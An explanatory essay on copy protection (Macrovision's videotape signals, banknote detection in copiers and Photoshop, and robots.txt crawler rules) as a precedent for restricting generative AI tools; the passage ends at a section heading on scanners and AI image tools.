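# Copy protection as a precedent for restricting AI tools: Macrovision, banknote detection and user-agent blocking

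## Copying tools built to refuse some copies

Copy protection covers the technical methods that owners of films, banknotes, texts and other works use to try to stop people from copying them. Some of these methods work through the copying tool. A video recorder or an image editor can copy almost anything, but it refuses to copy a few things, or spoils the copies, because someone designed either the tool or the thing copied to have that effect. Such a feature is a built-in limit. Film studios, central banks and website owners have each adopted one since the 1980s. The idea has gained new interest with generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request and sometimes reproduces works from its training data.

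In January 2004 a user of Photoshop CS, the new version of Adobe's image editor, reported that the program would not open a customer's picture of a US $20 note and instead displayed a message about the law on reproducing currency. According to Network World's *No can scan* (2004), the picture showed the note rippling like a flag, in colours far from the real ones, so a printout was unlikely to pass as real money. Adobe then admitted that it had added code to detect banknotes and had kept quiet about it because international bankers had asked it to, as reported by the Associated Press in a story CRN ran as *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*.

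By then film studios had used a copying limit of their own for nearly twenty years. Macrovision, a California company founded in 1983, licensed a system of the same name that added signals to tapes and discs so that video recorders made poor copies of them. The signals mislead the recorder's automatic gain control, which adjusts an incoming signal to a standard strength, but a television shows the original normally. The system first appeared in 1985 on Embassy's release of *The Cotton Club* and was aimed at households that rented a film and copied it on a second machine. By 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coding Scuttling Video Pirates*, Disney, Warner, MCA and other large companies used it on their important releases and paid up to ten cents a cassette. But Macrovision's president, Eugene Eidenberg, said the company would not license it to monthly pay-television channels, whose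 subscribers claimed a right to tape a film and watch it later.

Central banks had a similar worry about paper money once colour copiers became good enough to imitate it, and in the early 1990s the banks of the G10 group of large economies set up a study group. One measure was the EURion constellation, a pattern of five small circles on many banknotes that makes colour photocopiers refuse to copy them. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) describes the circles as 1 millimetre across, usually yellow, and easy to see in the blue part of a colour scan, where a copier can search for their arrangement. Personal computers and cheap scanners then gave people another way to copy banknotes. The study group's successor, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), commissioned the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), banknote-detecting code that central banks supply to makers of image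 software, scanners and printers. *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (Route Fifty, 2004) quotes a statement in which the Federal Reserve gave the growing illicit use of home computers and imaging software as its reason. CBCDG now has 36 member institutions, up from 27 at the time of the Photoshop affair, and the code is still in use. Adobe's staff gave Ripps the same explanation in December 2025, in *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it* (Ripps, 2025).

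Website owners first sought to restrict crawlers because some were overloading their servers. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, for search, for AI training or to answer a user's question. In 1993 and 1994 some crawlers sent requests too quickly, fetched the same files repeatedly, or set off scripts that did things such as cast votes. Martijn Koster, whose own site had been affected, proposed a standard that most of the people then writing crawlers agreed on in June 1994. Under it, the site owner puts a public text file, robots.txt, at a fixed address on the site and specifies in it what each crawler may fetch. Crawlers are listed by user agent, the name a browser or crawler gives when it contacts a website, and an asterisk covers every crawler not listed. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) described the arrangement as "not enforced by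 anybody". Owners can go further and set the server to refuse requests made under an unwanted user agent. The 1994 standard did not address copyright or what a crawler's operator did with the pages afterwards.

### Where a limit sits

These limits differ most in where they sit, and the place decides whose cooperation each one needs.

Studios paid to put Macrovision's signals on their tapes. The signals exploited a circuit that video recorders already had, so a customer's recorder spoiled the copy even though its manufacturer had not agreed to this. But the signals had to travel from the tape to the recorder, and a box between the two could strip them out. The Los Angeles Times was already describing such "Macro-eliminators" in 1988. Getting past a built-in limit, whether with a device, with software or by using a different tool, is circumvention.

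Photoshop CS checked every image for banknotes as it loaded and refused only those in which it detected one. Because the check ran inside the tool, central banks had to ask each toolmaker to install the detector. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* described adoption as voluntary. Some of Adobe's rivals had also agreed to install it. Network World's columnist objected that free editors such as GIMP would never all do so, which matters because a counterfeiter can avoid the detector by opening the scan in a program without it.

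A user-agent rule identifies a crawler by the name sent with its request, and the site owner knows little else about the crawler. Crawlers "set their own name", according to *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the modern standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, so an operator can give a false one. An operator can also read the site's robots.txt file and ignore it. The standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and recommends that site owners who want real control use a proper security measure, such as a login.

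Some copy protection systems are split between the item being copied and the tool. The CDS relies on a digital watermark, a mark in the note's artwork that software can find, and on a detector in the tool (Mitchell, *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*). The circles of the EURion constellation are also printed on the note. But neither mark prevents copying without a detector, and a copier that lacks one will reproduce the circles along with everything else, so it makes sense to class both systems as limits in the tool. Macrovision also moved toward the tool when films went to disc. A protected DVD carries only a few control bits, and a chip in the player adds the spoiling signal to the output, so the studios needed the player makers to take part.

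### How a generative AI system copies a work

A photocopier copies a work when the user presses the button, but a generative AI system may have copied it long before anyone asks for it. The copying has three steps: the developer collects the work, the model memorises part of it in training, and the system reproduces that part on request.

AI developers collect training data by ordinary copying on a very large scale. They send out crawlers, download ready-made datasets such as Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, and license some material from publishers. Some have also taken whole books from pirate libraries, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, published in May 2025. Developers then clean the material and discard what they do not want.

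Training is harder to picture as copying. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training software feeds it a passage, has it predict each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), and shifts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. Repeated over enormous amounts of text, this mostly teaches general patterns. A reader who has never opened *A Tale of Two Cities* can guess that "the age of foolishness" will follow "the age of wisdom", and a model can make the same guess from its general grasp of English. Sometimes, though, the model learns the passage itself. Researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the opening of Noam Chomsky's deliberately senseless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model gave "green" a probability of 20% after "Colorless", and every later word more than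 90%, which it could not have worked out from the meaning. An AI model's ability to reproduce passages or images from its training data is called memorisation.

AI companies dispute how far this counts as keeping a copy. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data. OpenAI described weights as large strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships, and memorisation as rare and unintended. The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann answer that the patterns a model learns can be very abstract or very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorised text. Their answer is more convincing, because a compressed file is also a string of numbers and it can hold a book. According to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*, the Office drew a similar comparison when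 it concluded that weights can contain copies of memorised works.

Reproduction happens when a model generates a reply to a request, word by word. If the request leads into a memorised passage, the model can output that passage more or less intact. However, people seldom use the model on its own. Developers build it into a larger system with filters, a user interface and other software, and many of these systems can search the web and pass the text of the pages they find to the model. Such a system can copy a page that was not used in training, collecting and reproducing it within the same conversation.

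Limits on AI tools could apply at several points, including the collection of training data. At that stage, the available tools are the ones website owners have had since the 1990s. Companies that choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models commit to obey robots.txt, not to circumvent effective technical protection, and to leave out websites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published*. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission has since asked for views on other signals rights holders could use to opt out.

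During training, a developer can remove duplicates, since a model is more likely to memorise repeated material, or leave a work out altogether. Regulators have been less keen to act at this stage. The final version of the EU code has no measure aimed at memorisation in the model, as COMMUNIA (2025) noted. It asks instead for "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing output. The usual safeguard is an output filter, which blocks or changes an AI system's output before the user sees it. This is the closest AI equivalent of the banknote detector, because it sits in the tool and has to recognise protected items. Macrovision's closest equivalent would be an alteration to a published work that spoils whatever a model learns from it, without the developer's help.

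An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run, but the download doesn't include output filters that are part of the developer's surrounding system. Meta released the weights of Llama 3, and Perplexity and Nvidia used them to train their own models. Those weights already reflected whatever Meta did or didn't do when collecting its data and training on it.

### Four questions about any limit

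Whether a limit works depends partly on whether it recognises the right things. A false positive is the refusal of something lawful, and a false negative is the acceptance of something the limit should have refused. If the forum user was right about the law, the rippling 20-dollar note was a false positive. Lawfulness often depends on facts outside the image, but a detector can only examine the design. Princeton CITP's *Photoshop and Currency* explains that US rules allowed one-sided pictures of notes much larger or smaller than the real one, provided that the maker destroyed all copies after their final use. Adobe's Kevin Connor acknowledged in a draft reply to customers, which Foster (2004) circulated within the Federal Reserve in *Cat's out of the bag*, that the code would stop people from scanning their own banknotes even for entirely legal purposes. So a detector that never mistakes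 a holiday photograph for money may still produce many false positives by refusing lawful copies of notes. Tests of working products can measure recognition for banknotes, and experiments on AI models can measure it for memorised text and for output filters.

Recognition is of little use unless toolmakers adopt the limit. For crawlers, web traffic shows whether a program keeps visiting a site that has asked it to stay away. Laws, licences and court cases help explain why a maker complies. Adobe agreed to a request from central banks, while makers of video recorders had no decision to make when the signal came on the tape.

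These limits are meant to reduce copying, but that effect is the hardest to establish. Official counts of counterfeit notes exist, but the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group describes its Counterfeit Deterrence System as one layer of protection among several, and a fall in counterfeits could equally come from better paper, better policing or a public that checks its change. A detection system might recognise every banknote and run in every well-known image editor without reducing forgeries, if forgers move to other software.

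Copying restrictions also cause problems for lawful users. Their tools refuse some copies, sometimes with little explanation, and depend on code whose makers keep its workings secret. Some of Macrovision's early critics had rented a film and played it on an ordinary television without trying to copy it, then returned the cassette because the picture kept darkening and brightening.

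## How Macrovision spoiled copies of videotapes

Macrovision depended on televisions and video recorders using the same signal differently. Its inventor, John Ryan, looked for changes to a film's signal that a television would ignore but a recorder would react to. He found two, one that darkens the copy and another that ruins its colours.

An analogue television draws its picture in horizontal lines, from top to bottom. Stanford University's *Macrovision Demystified*, a student project from about 2000, gives the American standard as 525 lines, of which only 480 carry the picture. The rest are transmitted while the beam that lights the screen returns to the top. Viewers never see these lines, which hold timing signals and captions.

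Engineers measure the strength of the signal on a scale where black is about 0 and full white is 100. Each line begins with a synchronising pulse, a brief drop to −40 that makes the television start a new line. The drop is the same size whatever the picture shows, so a recorder can use it to judge the signal's strength. If the automatic gain control measures a drop of only 20, the signal has arrived too weak, and the circuit doubles it before it goes on the tape. If the drop measures 80, the circuit halves the signal.

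Ryan's method makes the recorder mismeasure the strength of the video signal. His first version, from 1983, added a strong pulse just after the synchronising pulse, where the recorder takes its reading. *Method and apparatus for processing a video signal* reports that the recorder then behaves as though the signal were at about 350% of its normal level, and records it at about 30%. But televisions set their black level at the same moment, so the pulses could darken the original too. At first he dealt with this by adding them to only some lines, such as every third one. In a patent filed in 1985, he moved them into the hidden lines, where televisions do not normally set their black level. He added these pulses in pairs, each a short drop that the recorder cannot tell from a real synchronising pulse, followed by a jump to white or slightly above.

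Suppose the added pulses jump to 115 units, and an idealised recorder takes its reading only from them and corrects for it fully. The circuit normally measures a difference of 40 units between the bottom of a synchronising pulse, at −40, and the level that follows it. It now measures 155 units, from −40 to 115, so it multiplies the whole signal by 40/155, or about 0.26. White, which should be at 100, is recorded at 26, a dark grey, and a medium grey at 50 drops to 13, which is nearly black. The real synchronising pulses shrink from 40 units to about 10, so a television playing the copy may also have trouble finding where each line starts, which would make the picture unstable.

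The added pulses varied in strength, so a viewer could not correct the copy by turning up the brightness once, as they could if it were evenly dark. The *Digital Versatile Disc (DVD) Player / Digital Video Cassette Recorder (DVCR) License Agreement* (FindLaw, 1997) describes pulses that cycle between zero and 117 units. Macrovision granted this licence in February 1997 to JVC, the Japanese company behind the VHS tape format. As the pulses grew and shrank, the recorder turned its gain down and up again, and the copy kept fading and recovering.

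Most televisions showed the original normally because they had no such circuit, according to a reply by Jeroen Stessen, a television designer at Philips, in Goldwasser's collection *What is the deal with Macrovision copy protection?*. Stessen adds that designing a set that ignores the pulses completely is "far from trivial".

### Colour stripes and discs

Ryan's other method works on colour. An analogue signal carries colour on a fast, regular wave, whose timing against a reference determines the hue. Each line starts with a sample of the reference, about nine cycles long, called the colour burst. A television uses the bursts to keep an internal oscillator in step. The oscillator takes a few milliseconds to respond, or dozens of lines, so errors in a few bursts don't affect the colours on the screen.

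A recorder has to react faster because its tape never runs at a perfectly steady speed, and each small change in speed shifts the colours. It checks the burst on every line and adjusts that line's colours to match. In *Method and apparatus for modifying the color burst to prohibit videotape recording*, Ryan shifted the timing of the bursts but left the picture alone, so the recorder's correction spoiled colours that had been right. He switched the bursts back and forth about a thousand times a second, a rate he picked for its "maximum annoyance value".

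Macrovision sold a later form of this as Colorstripe, used mainly with discs, which produced bands of wrong colour across the copy. Firms that duplicated videotapes ran the film through a Macrovision box that put the brightness pulses on the tape itself. With a DVD, a chip in the player added them. According to Macrovision's *Analog Protection System* (2003), a set of slides for an industry discussion group, the disc could instruct the player to add the pulses alone or with either of two patterns of colour stripe. Cable and satellite boxes could receive the same instruction along with the programme.

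By 2001 manufacturers had put Macrovision's system in nearly every cable box sold in America, but pay-per-view companies hardly used it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Near-Lock on Content Security* (2001). In 1993 Bill Krepick, then a Macrovision vice president, had explained the lack of interest by saying that pay-per-view was too small a market for the studios to care about.

### How often the copies failed

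Macrovision's *It Only Takes One VCR To Make Illegal Copies* (1997), a sales brochure for film companies, claimed that the company's system substantially distorted copies on about 95% of the video recorders in the market. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported that the system worked only about 70% of the time, because some combinations of recorders neutralised it. The newspaper's *Copying Protection Pays Off* (1993) reported that Macrovision itself acknowledged a failure rate of about 20%. The Stanford project attributes to Macrovision an estimate that 85% of recorders had the necessary circuit.

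Some of the gap may come from counting different things. A share of recorders is not the same as a share of copying attempts, and discs could use Colorstripe as well as the brightness pulses. None of these sources describes a test on a sample of recorders or states how bad a copy had to be to count as spoiled. Ryan's patents mention experiments on several machines but give no success rates. The JVC licence does define success, as the copy losing at least 65% of its signal strength with the pulses at full strength. The idealised recorder above loses about 74%. But the 65% figure was a standard for JVC to meet, and it doesn't show how many recorders in people's homes met it. For tapes, 70% to 80% is the more believable range, since the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate its failures.

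By Macrovision's count, its system was on more than 1.8 billion cassettes by 1997, and the company estimated that people had watched these 10 billion times. Every major Hollywood studio was a customer, including Paramount and RCA/Columbia, the two that had held out in 1988. These figures measure how widely studios used the system, not how well it prevented copying, although studios would presumably have stopped paying eventually if recorders had ignored the pulses.

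Studios kept using Macrovision at least while tapes still sold, but they became more selective. Disney's home-video business signed an agreement through 2004, according to Widescreen Review's *Macrovision Signs Long Term Contract With Disney/Buena Vista* (1999), and Universal signed for five years in the same month. The system was on roughly half of all prerecorded cassettes in 1993 but about 35% in 2001, when it was on 70% of DVD films. Studios kept it for their most valuable tapes, partly because a copy of a tape is worse than the original. Copying a tape also took two recorders, and most households had only one, whereas most homes with a DVD player had a recorder to connect to it. In a comment under Hackaday's *Rolling Old School with Copy Protection from the 1980s*, a reader recalls that film companies later stopped paying because they cared only about digital piracy. That fits the trend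 for tapes, but it is one person's recollection.

The only figures on actual copying come from a survey that Macrovision commissioned from the research firm Schulman, Ronca and Bucuvalas. People who admitted copying prerecorded tapes made 25 million copies, down from 32 million in the firm's 1990 survey, even though the number of recorders had grown by 8 million. The newspaper reported this as a saving of about $103 million a year in sales and rentals. The survey is weak evidence for the system's effect because it relied on people admitting to copying, both rounds came at least five years after the system's launch, and half the cassettes had no protection. Copying may also have fallen because renting a film again was cheaper. A representative of recorder manufacturers told the US Senate in 1986 that nobody would spend $6 or $8 on a rental and a blank tape when renting the film again cost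 $1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* (1986). Comparing protected and unprotected films would have helped to separate these explanations, but the newspaper's account of the survey does not include such a comparison.

### Faults on original tapes

Macrovision also had to let the original tape play normally, and at first it sometimes failed to. After *The Cotton Club* came out in 1985, retailers reported that customers were angry about "defective" cassettes. Meir Hed, who co-owned a chain of video shops in Los Angeles, complained that Macrovision was "creating more problems than it was solving". A shop manager in Ventura had customers return cassettes because the picture faded, and also reported films that had lost their captions.

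Macrovision's president, Eugene Eidenberg, admitted to problems with *The Cotton Club*, which he said arose because the system was still experimental. He denied most of the other problems and said that shops and customers blamed Macrovision for faults it had not caused. He said some customers had two recorders connected together and had put the cassette in the wrong one.

His explanation is plausible for the fading pictures. The pulses make a recorder's picture swing between dark and light, so a film that passed through a second recorder on its way to the television could look like a bad copy. But that doesn't make it the customer's fault. Twenty years later, Macrovision's 2007 *Video Copy Protection FAQ* was still explaining the problem to viewers whose DVDs went very dim when played through a recorder. It concedes that some recorders keep part of their recording circuitry active even when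 they are not recording. According to the Stanford project, people connected DVD players this way because many televisions had no suitable socket, or had one that was already in use. These viewers were watching a film they had paid for, but the copy protection spoiled the picture as if they were copying it.

Connections do not explain every complaint. Captions travel in the hidden lines, where Macrovision put its pulses, so the shop manager's report of missing captions is at least technically credible. Some televisions also had faults. Ryan notes in his patent that many sets did not fully darken the screen while the beam returned to the top, so they could show the pulses as visible marks. He suggested blanking a few extra lines at the top and bottom that most sets cut off anyway. Stessen adds that the pulses could disturb the brightness or stability of some televisions, and that complex sets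 seemed to be affected more than older, simpler ones.

By late 1988, several retailers who had complained said the problems had stopped. The company credited refinements to the system, and in 1993 Krepick added that many of the complaints had come from people the system had prevented from copying. Television makers also adjusted their products so that viewers would not notice the copy protection, though they gained nothing from it. Under the 1997 licence, JVC agreed that its televisions would show protected films without any fault that could make "critical consumers" complain. The licence set tolerances, including a 1% limit on changes in the set's gain as the pulses rose and fell.

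### Why the system weakened

Macrovision had to work with hundreds of millions of recorders and televisions that people already owned, which limited how effective its signals could be. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office's *Apparatus and Method for Comprehensive Copy Protection for Video Platforms*, a 1995 patent text that builds on Ryan's inventions, explains that engineers had designed recorders to record any standard signal, so a signal that spoils copies must be non-standard, yet every existing television must still display it. The patent text concludes that it is very difficult to get much above 80% effectiveness under those conditions.

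The alternative was to fit every recorder with a detector that would stop the machine when it found a protected film. According to the patent, such a system would be essentially 100% effective if every manufacturer took part, but pirates would buy the machines of any manufacturer that didn't. In 1986 the film industry asked the US Senate to make detectors compulsory, and its chief lobbyist, Jack Valenti, put the cost at less than 15 cents a recorder. James Fifield, the head of the video company CBS/Fox, told the senators that manufacturers probably wouldn't fit detectors voluntarily, because customers would choose a rival's machine that could still copy films.

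For its first decade, the system relied on how manufacturers happened to have designed one circuit. Recorders without it, or with a version that reacted differently, made good copies. Stessen says JVC reached a deal under which every VHS recorder made under its licence after a certain date would respond to the pulses, but the 1997 agreement covers only recorders that JVC and its affiliates made or sold. JVC agreed to keep the response in its designs and owed nothing as long as its recorders and televisions complied. Otherwise it would owe $100,000 and at least $5 for each DVD player or digital recorder it sold. Macrovision now needed manufacturers to preserve what had been a quirk of the hardware, and a US law passed in 1998 eventually required new analogue recorders to respond to the pulses too.

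Companies that sold boxes for stripping out the pulses usually called them stabilisers and advertised them as a cure for poor pictures. Xantech, a Californian maker of video accessories, began shipping its Picture Perfect Video Tape Descrambler in late 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *MCA Scores in Its Case Against Video Decoder*, Xantech's president said the company had developed it for people who could not watch tapes they had rented. Stessen says that the boxes were officially for better viewing but that shops unofficially sold them for copying. The official purpose was not just a pretext, because the system did spoil the picture on some original tapes.

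It is hard to tell how much the boxes mattered. Macrovision's survey found them in only two homes per thousand, and Krepick dismissed them as "small potatoes". If he was right, recorders that ignored the pulses probably made more copies possible than the boxes did, unless box owners copied far more than everyone else. Macrovision still took the boxes seriously enough to hold patents on removing its own signals, which let it sue sellers for infringement. Owen (2006), a US judge's order in *Macrovision Corporation v. Sima Products Corporation*, interprets the wording of two of these patents. One describes restoring altered colour bursts to normal, so colour stripes could be removed too, although the company's 2003 slides had listed as an advantage that black boxes did not remove them.

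Digital recording was a more basic problem. A digital recorder stores the visible lines as numbers and discards the hidden ones. On playback, it generates new hidden lines with normal timing signals and without the added pulses. The pulses might still upset a circuit at the recorder's input, but a manufacturer could design the recorder to avoid that. The 1995 patent had already described analogue protection as "not useful in the digital domain".

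Macrovision responded in 2003 by asking manufacturers for the detector that the film industry had failed to get in 1986. In its slides, the company proposed a cheap chip that would detect the pulses in the incoming signal. A recorder could then block the recording, or store the film and put the pulses back into its analogue output. In such a machine the pulses no longer damage anything and serve only as a mark, like the circles on a banknote. A recorder without the detector would lose them. The company conceded in the same slides that its system was easier to circumvent than a digital watermark.

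A computer that reads the files on a DVD directly avoids the problem because it doesn't use the player's analogue output, so the chip has no signal to spoil. By 2007 Macrovision was selling a separate product, RipGuard, to prevent this kind of copying. It had no analogue protection for high-definition pictures. In December 2007 Macrovision agreed to buy Gemstar-TV Guide, a publisher of television listings. Macrovision's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2008, lists on-screen programme guides and databases of film and music information alongside copy protection.

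## What tests revealed about banknote detection

Colour photocopiers already had a banknote detector when Macrovision asked recorder makers to fit a detector in 2003. Central banks did not announce what the banknote detector looked for. Most public knowledge of it, and of the newer detector in image software, comes from outsiders who tested these products with notes and altered pictures of notes and recorded which ones the products rejected.

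### The circles on the notes

Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, found the pattern in early 2002, weeks after euro notes came into circulation. According to the encyclopaedia article *EURion constellation*, he discovered the circles on the 10-euro note while experimenting with a Xerox colour photocopier that would not copy banknotes. He called the pattern EURion because the circles resembled the constellation Orion and EUR is the standard code for the euro.

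Kuhn suggested that a copier could find the circles by running a matched filter on the blue channel of a scan, where yellow ink looks dark. The filter slides a template of one circle across the image and scores how well each spot fits it. The copier would then check whether five of the spots form the right arrangement. The designers had disguised the circles as musical notes on the £20 note and as the zeros of small yellow 20s in the background of the new $20 note.

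The pattern's designer is less certain. In *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, Clayton (2004) told a cryptography mailing list that people believed Omron, a Japanese electronics company, had invented it, but he called this hearsay.

An Omron patent makes the story more believable. *Image processing device and method for identifying an input image* (Katoh, Ohmae and colleagues, 1998) was meant to replace an existing copier system that scanned each note four times. The copier looked for the note's watermark on the first scan and worked out the note's exact position and angle on the second. It then checked for a red seal in the right place, and used the last scan to block the copy. A folded corner could upset the measurements. The copier recognised only notes whose features its makers had stored in it, so it could not recognise a note issued after it left the factory.

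Katoh and colleagues proposed printing the same small pattern on every document that people may not copy. A copier then only has to detect that pattern, so an old machine can recognise a new note. In one version, the pattern is a ring of identical marks around a central one. The copier treats each mark it finds as a possible centre and counts the marks at the right distance from it. A mark in exactly the right place counts as 1, and one slightly out of place counts as 0.8 or 0.5, which allows for bad printing. The inventors also suggested decoy marks, to make tampering harder, and variations in the pattern to indicate a note's denomination.

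The patent's main example has ten marks around the centre, so the patent shows that Omron was working on this kind of pattern but not that it designed the five circles. The dates are consistent with Omron having designed them. It filed the US application in January 1995, and the circles have appeared on many notes since 1997, according to *Recognizing Banknote Patterns for Protecting Economic Transactions*, by Nieves, Ruiz-Agundez and García Bringas. Clayton mentions a suggestion that combinations of the five-circle units identify the issuing bank, which would resemble the patent's coding, but he knew of no firm results.

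Murdoch (2004) reported in *Software Detection of Currency* that the pattern of circles was both necessary and sufficient to stop the photocopier tested. The copier did not refuse an item without the circles, and the circles alone made it refuse. In the simplest demonstration, which Clayton describes, five circles on an otherwise blank sheet made a copier indicate that it had found currency. Neither author names the model, and the results may not apply to every make.

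Nieves and his colleagues, at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, later varied the pattern more systematically, changing its number, direction, colour, size and completeness. They found that one complete constellation was enough to trigger detection, in any orientation. The Omron inventors had suggested that copiers should block copying only after detecting several patterns, so that an ordinary document with one similar pattern would not set them off. The products in the Deusto tests evidently lacked that safeguard.

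So a copier of this kind cannot distinguish a banknote from a letter with five circles on it. The patent relies on the pattern being very unlikely to appear on ordinary documents, but anyone who learns the pattern can add it to their own. Nieves and colleagues proposed using the circles to protect other documents from copying.

### Feeding pictures to Photoshop

People at first assumed that the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) in Photoshop CS looked for the same circles. Murdoch, who also worked at Cambridge, tested this on Photoshop and on Jasc's image editor, Paint Shop Pro. Neither he, Adobe nor Jasc could read the detector's source code, so he used black-box testing. He automatically generated altered pictures of banknotes, fed them to the detector and recorded which ones it recognised as currency.

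One piece of a £10 note contained every known copy of the constellation of circles, but the detector did not recognise it. It did recognise a piece one column of pixels wider, even after Murdoch had blanked out the circles. The circles were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for detection. Both programs also refused a picture of the new $20 note from Adobe's user forum, even though it contained no constellation.

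Murdoch then tested whether the detector relied on colour, since some printers reportedly recognise money by its mix of colours. He made another picture with exactly the same mix as the $20 image, and the detector did not recognise it, so the mix of colours alone could not explain the refusals.

The detector could recognise a note from a small part of it. Murdoch marked points 500 pixels apart on a scan of an English £20 note, 3,524 pixels wide and 1,906 high, and looked for the smallest square from each point that the detector still recognised. The smallest squares were about 320 by 320 pixels, or roughly 1.5% of the note's area, but other parts of the note needed much larger squares. In *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, Murdoch and Laurie (2004) reported that the detector responded most strongly to areas with techniques resembling screen angle modulation, in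 which the printer changes the angle of lines too fine for people to see.

This is more consistent with the digital watermark the CDS relies on than with a detector trained to recognise a £20 note by its appearance. It also means the detector can reject a picture containing only a fragment of a note, which is no use to a forger on its own.

Other evidence showed that the two editors shared a detector. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro agreed on every borderline picture Murdoch describes, and he found DMRC, the stock ticker of the watermarking company Digimarc, inside the software. News reports later confirmed that Digimarc had developed the detector for the central banks.

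Murdoch also noticed that ordinary photographs opened quickly and an unaltered banknote soon produced the error message. But altered notes on the borderline of detection took a few extra seconds before the program either opened or refused them.

He suggested that the detector runs a series of tests, each adding to a score for how much the image resembles a banknote. If the score rises above an upper limit, the program refuses the image, and if it falls below a lower limit, the program opens it. If the score lies between them, the program runs another test, presumably slower and more accurate. A holiday photograph would score low on the quick tests and open without further delay. This explanation is plausible, and the design would suit an image editor, since almost none of the images people open in one are banknotes. However, the delays don't prove it, because a single test that searches harder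 for a damaged mark could also take longer on an altered note.

Murdoch and Ben Laurie later examined the program as it ran. According to their slides, it splits the image into segments, sharpens them and converts them into frequencies, which show how often fine patterns repeat. It also compares each pixel with the average of its neighbours. A later step uses log-polar coordinates, which plot points by angle and distance so that a rotation becomes a shift. The slides give no reason for this step, but it would help the software find the same mark whatever angle the note was scanned at.

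### What the tests leave unknown

Black-box tests are much better at ruling out features a detector might need than at showing what it looks for. A single refused image without circles shows that the detector does not need them, but many different rules could produce the same refusals on the images tested.

These tests are also poor at measuring rare mistakes. Murdoch could not generate a false positive, meaning a picture of something else that the detector took for money. But he concentrated on altered banknotes and does not report how many unrelated pictures he tried. If a detector wrongly refuses one picture in 10,000, someone who tests 1,000 pictures still has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistake, and would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. His result suggests that mistakes are not frequent, but it cannot show how rare they are.

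Customer complaints also offer some evidence that Photoshop CS did not often mistake family photographs for money. The program came out in November 2003, but the public learned of its banknote check only in January 2004. In an email published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Adobe's Kevin Connor wrote that the online outcry had taken "a little longer than I expected". Frequent mistakes would probably have led to complaints sooner, and the complaints in the press concerned pictures of real notes.

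Early testers disagreed about which notes the CDS covered. Krebs and others, whose tests Network World reported, found that it recognised only the new $20 and $100 notes and some British notes. Bradner's *Cisco next time?* (2004) discussed Photoshop's check in the same newspaper that month, and *Anti-Counterfeiting Software* (2004), in the collectors' newsletter The E-Sylum, reprints his results. His copy of Photoshop recognised the new $20 note, 10 and 20-euro notes, three Canadian notes and the English £20, but not the US $100 or any $20 note of the old design.

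The testers may have used scans of different quality, or different versions of the $100 note. Neither account gives enough detail to tell. The result for the old $20 is easier to explain, since a detector that relies on a watermark in the artwork cannot recognize a note designed without one.

The central banks have not published the algorithm or its error rates. In 2004 even Adobe had to ask about the detector's limits. In another email that EFF published, Connor told the central banks that images of no use for counterfeiting "really shouldn't be excluded" and asked whether Digimarc should deal with the question. Digimarc could presumably have answered, but an independent researcher can still check the answer only by running experiments like Murdoch's.

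### Why doubtful images get through

Murdoch concluded that the designers had preferred false negatives to false positives, so a doubtful image is more likely to open than not. This is mostly because few of the images people open show banknotes, so even a low rate of false positives could block more legitimate images than banknotes.

Suppose that people open a million images, and only one is a banknote. The detector recognises that note but wrongly refuses one in every 10,000 of the other images, or about 100. It has treated 99.99% of the images correctly, but about 100 of its 101 refusals are wrong, so a customer who sees the error message is almost certainly not opening a banknote.

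In general, the number of wrong refusals for each right one is

(share of other images × rate of wrong refusal) ÷ (share of banknotes × rate of recognition).

Because banknotes are so rare, the designers can keep the ratio of wrong to correct refusals down only by making wrong refusals extremely rare too. They might do this by requiring stronger evidence before the program refuses an image. Suppose this cuts wrong refusals to one in 10 million, but the detector now misses half the banknotes. Out of 10 million images, 10 of them banknotes, it would refuse five notes and one other image. The earlier version would have refused all 10 notes and about 1,000 other images.

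All of these rates are invented, since nobody has published the real ones. But according to a company statement that Murdoch cites, Adobe rejected earlier versions of the detector because they produced too many false positives. In Wired's *Currency Detector Easy to Defeat* (2004), Connor said that Adobe wanted the code to run without slowing or crashing Photoshop, and without telling customers that "a picture of someone's grandmother is a $20 bill". He admitted that people could get round the check and probably always would be able to, and said that trying to make it "ironclad" would start to disrupt people's work.

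Adobe had good reason to worry about wrong refusals, because customers would blame Adobe for them, while any benefit from fewer forgeries would go to the public. Connor warned the banks by email that the affair might begin "affecting our sales".

The arithmetic also counts refusing the one banknote image as a success, though the person opening it may be an advertiser or a teacher with a lawful use for it. Murdoch's tests could not detect such false positives.

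The Register (2004) interviewed one such customer, Sheldon, whose company, Plexus, occasionally needed to work with pictures of money. He complained that Photoshop blocked the images even if a user followed the banks' guidelines, and that Adobe offered no patch. Plexus did not want to return to Photoshop 7 and lose the newer version's other features.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group tells consumers that they will notice no difference in the performance of products with the CDS. That is probably true of nearly everyone, and Connor made a similar argument to the Associated Press, saying the average consumer would never encounter the check. The group directs people who do work like Sheldon's to get approved images from the central bank or another authority, so lawful users have to ask for pictures they could otherwise have made themselves.

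### Scanners and AI image tools since 2004

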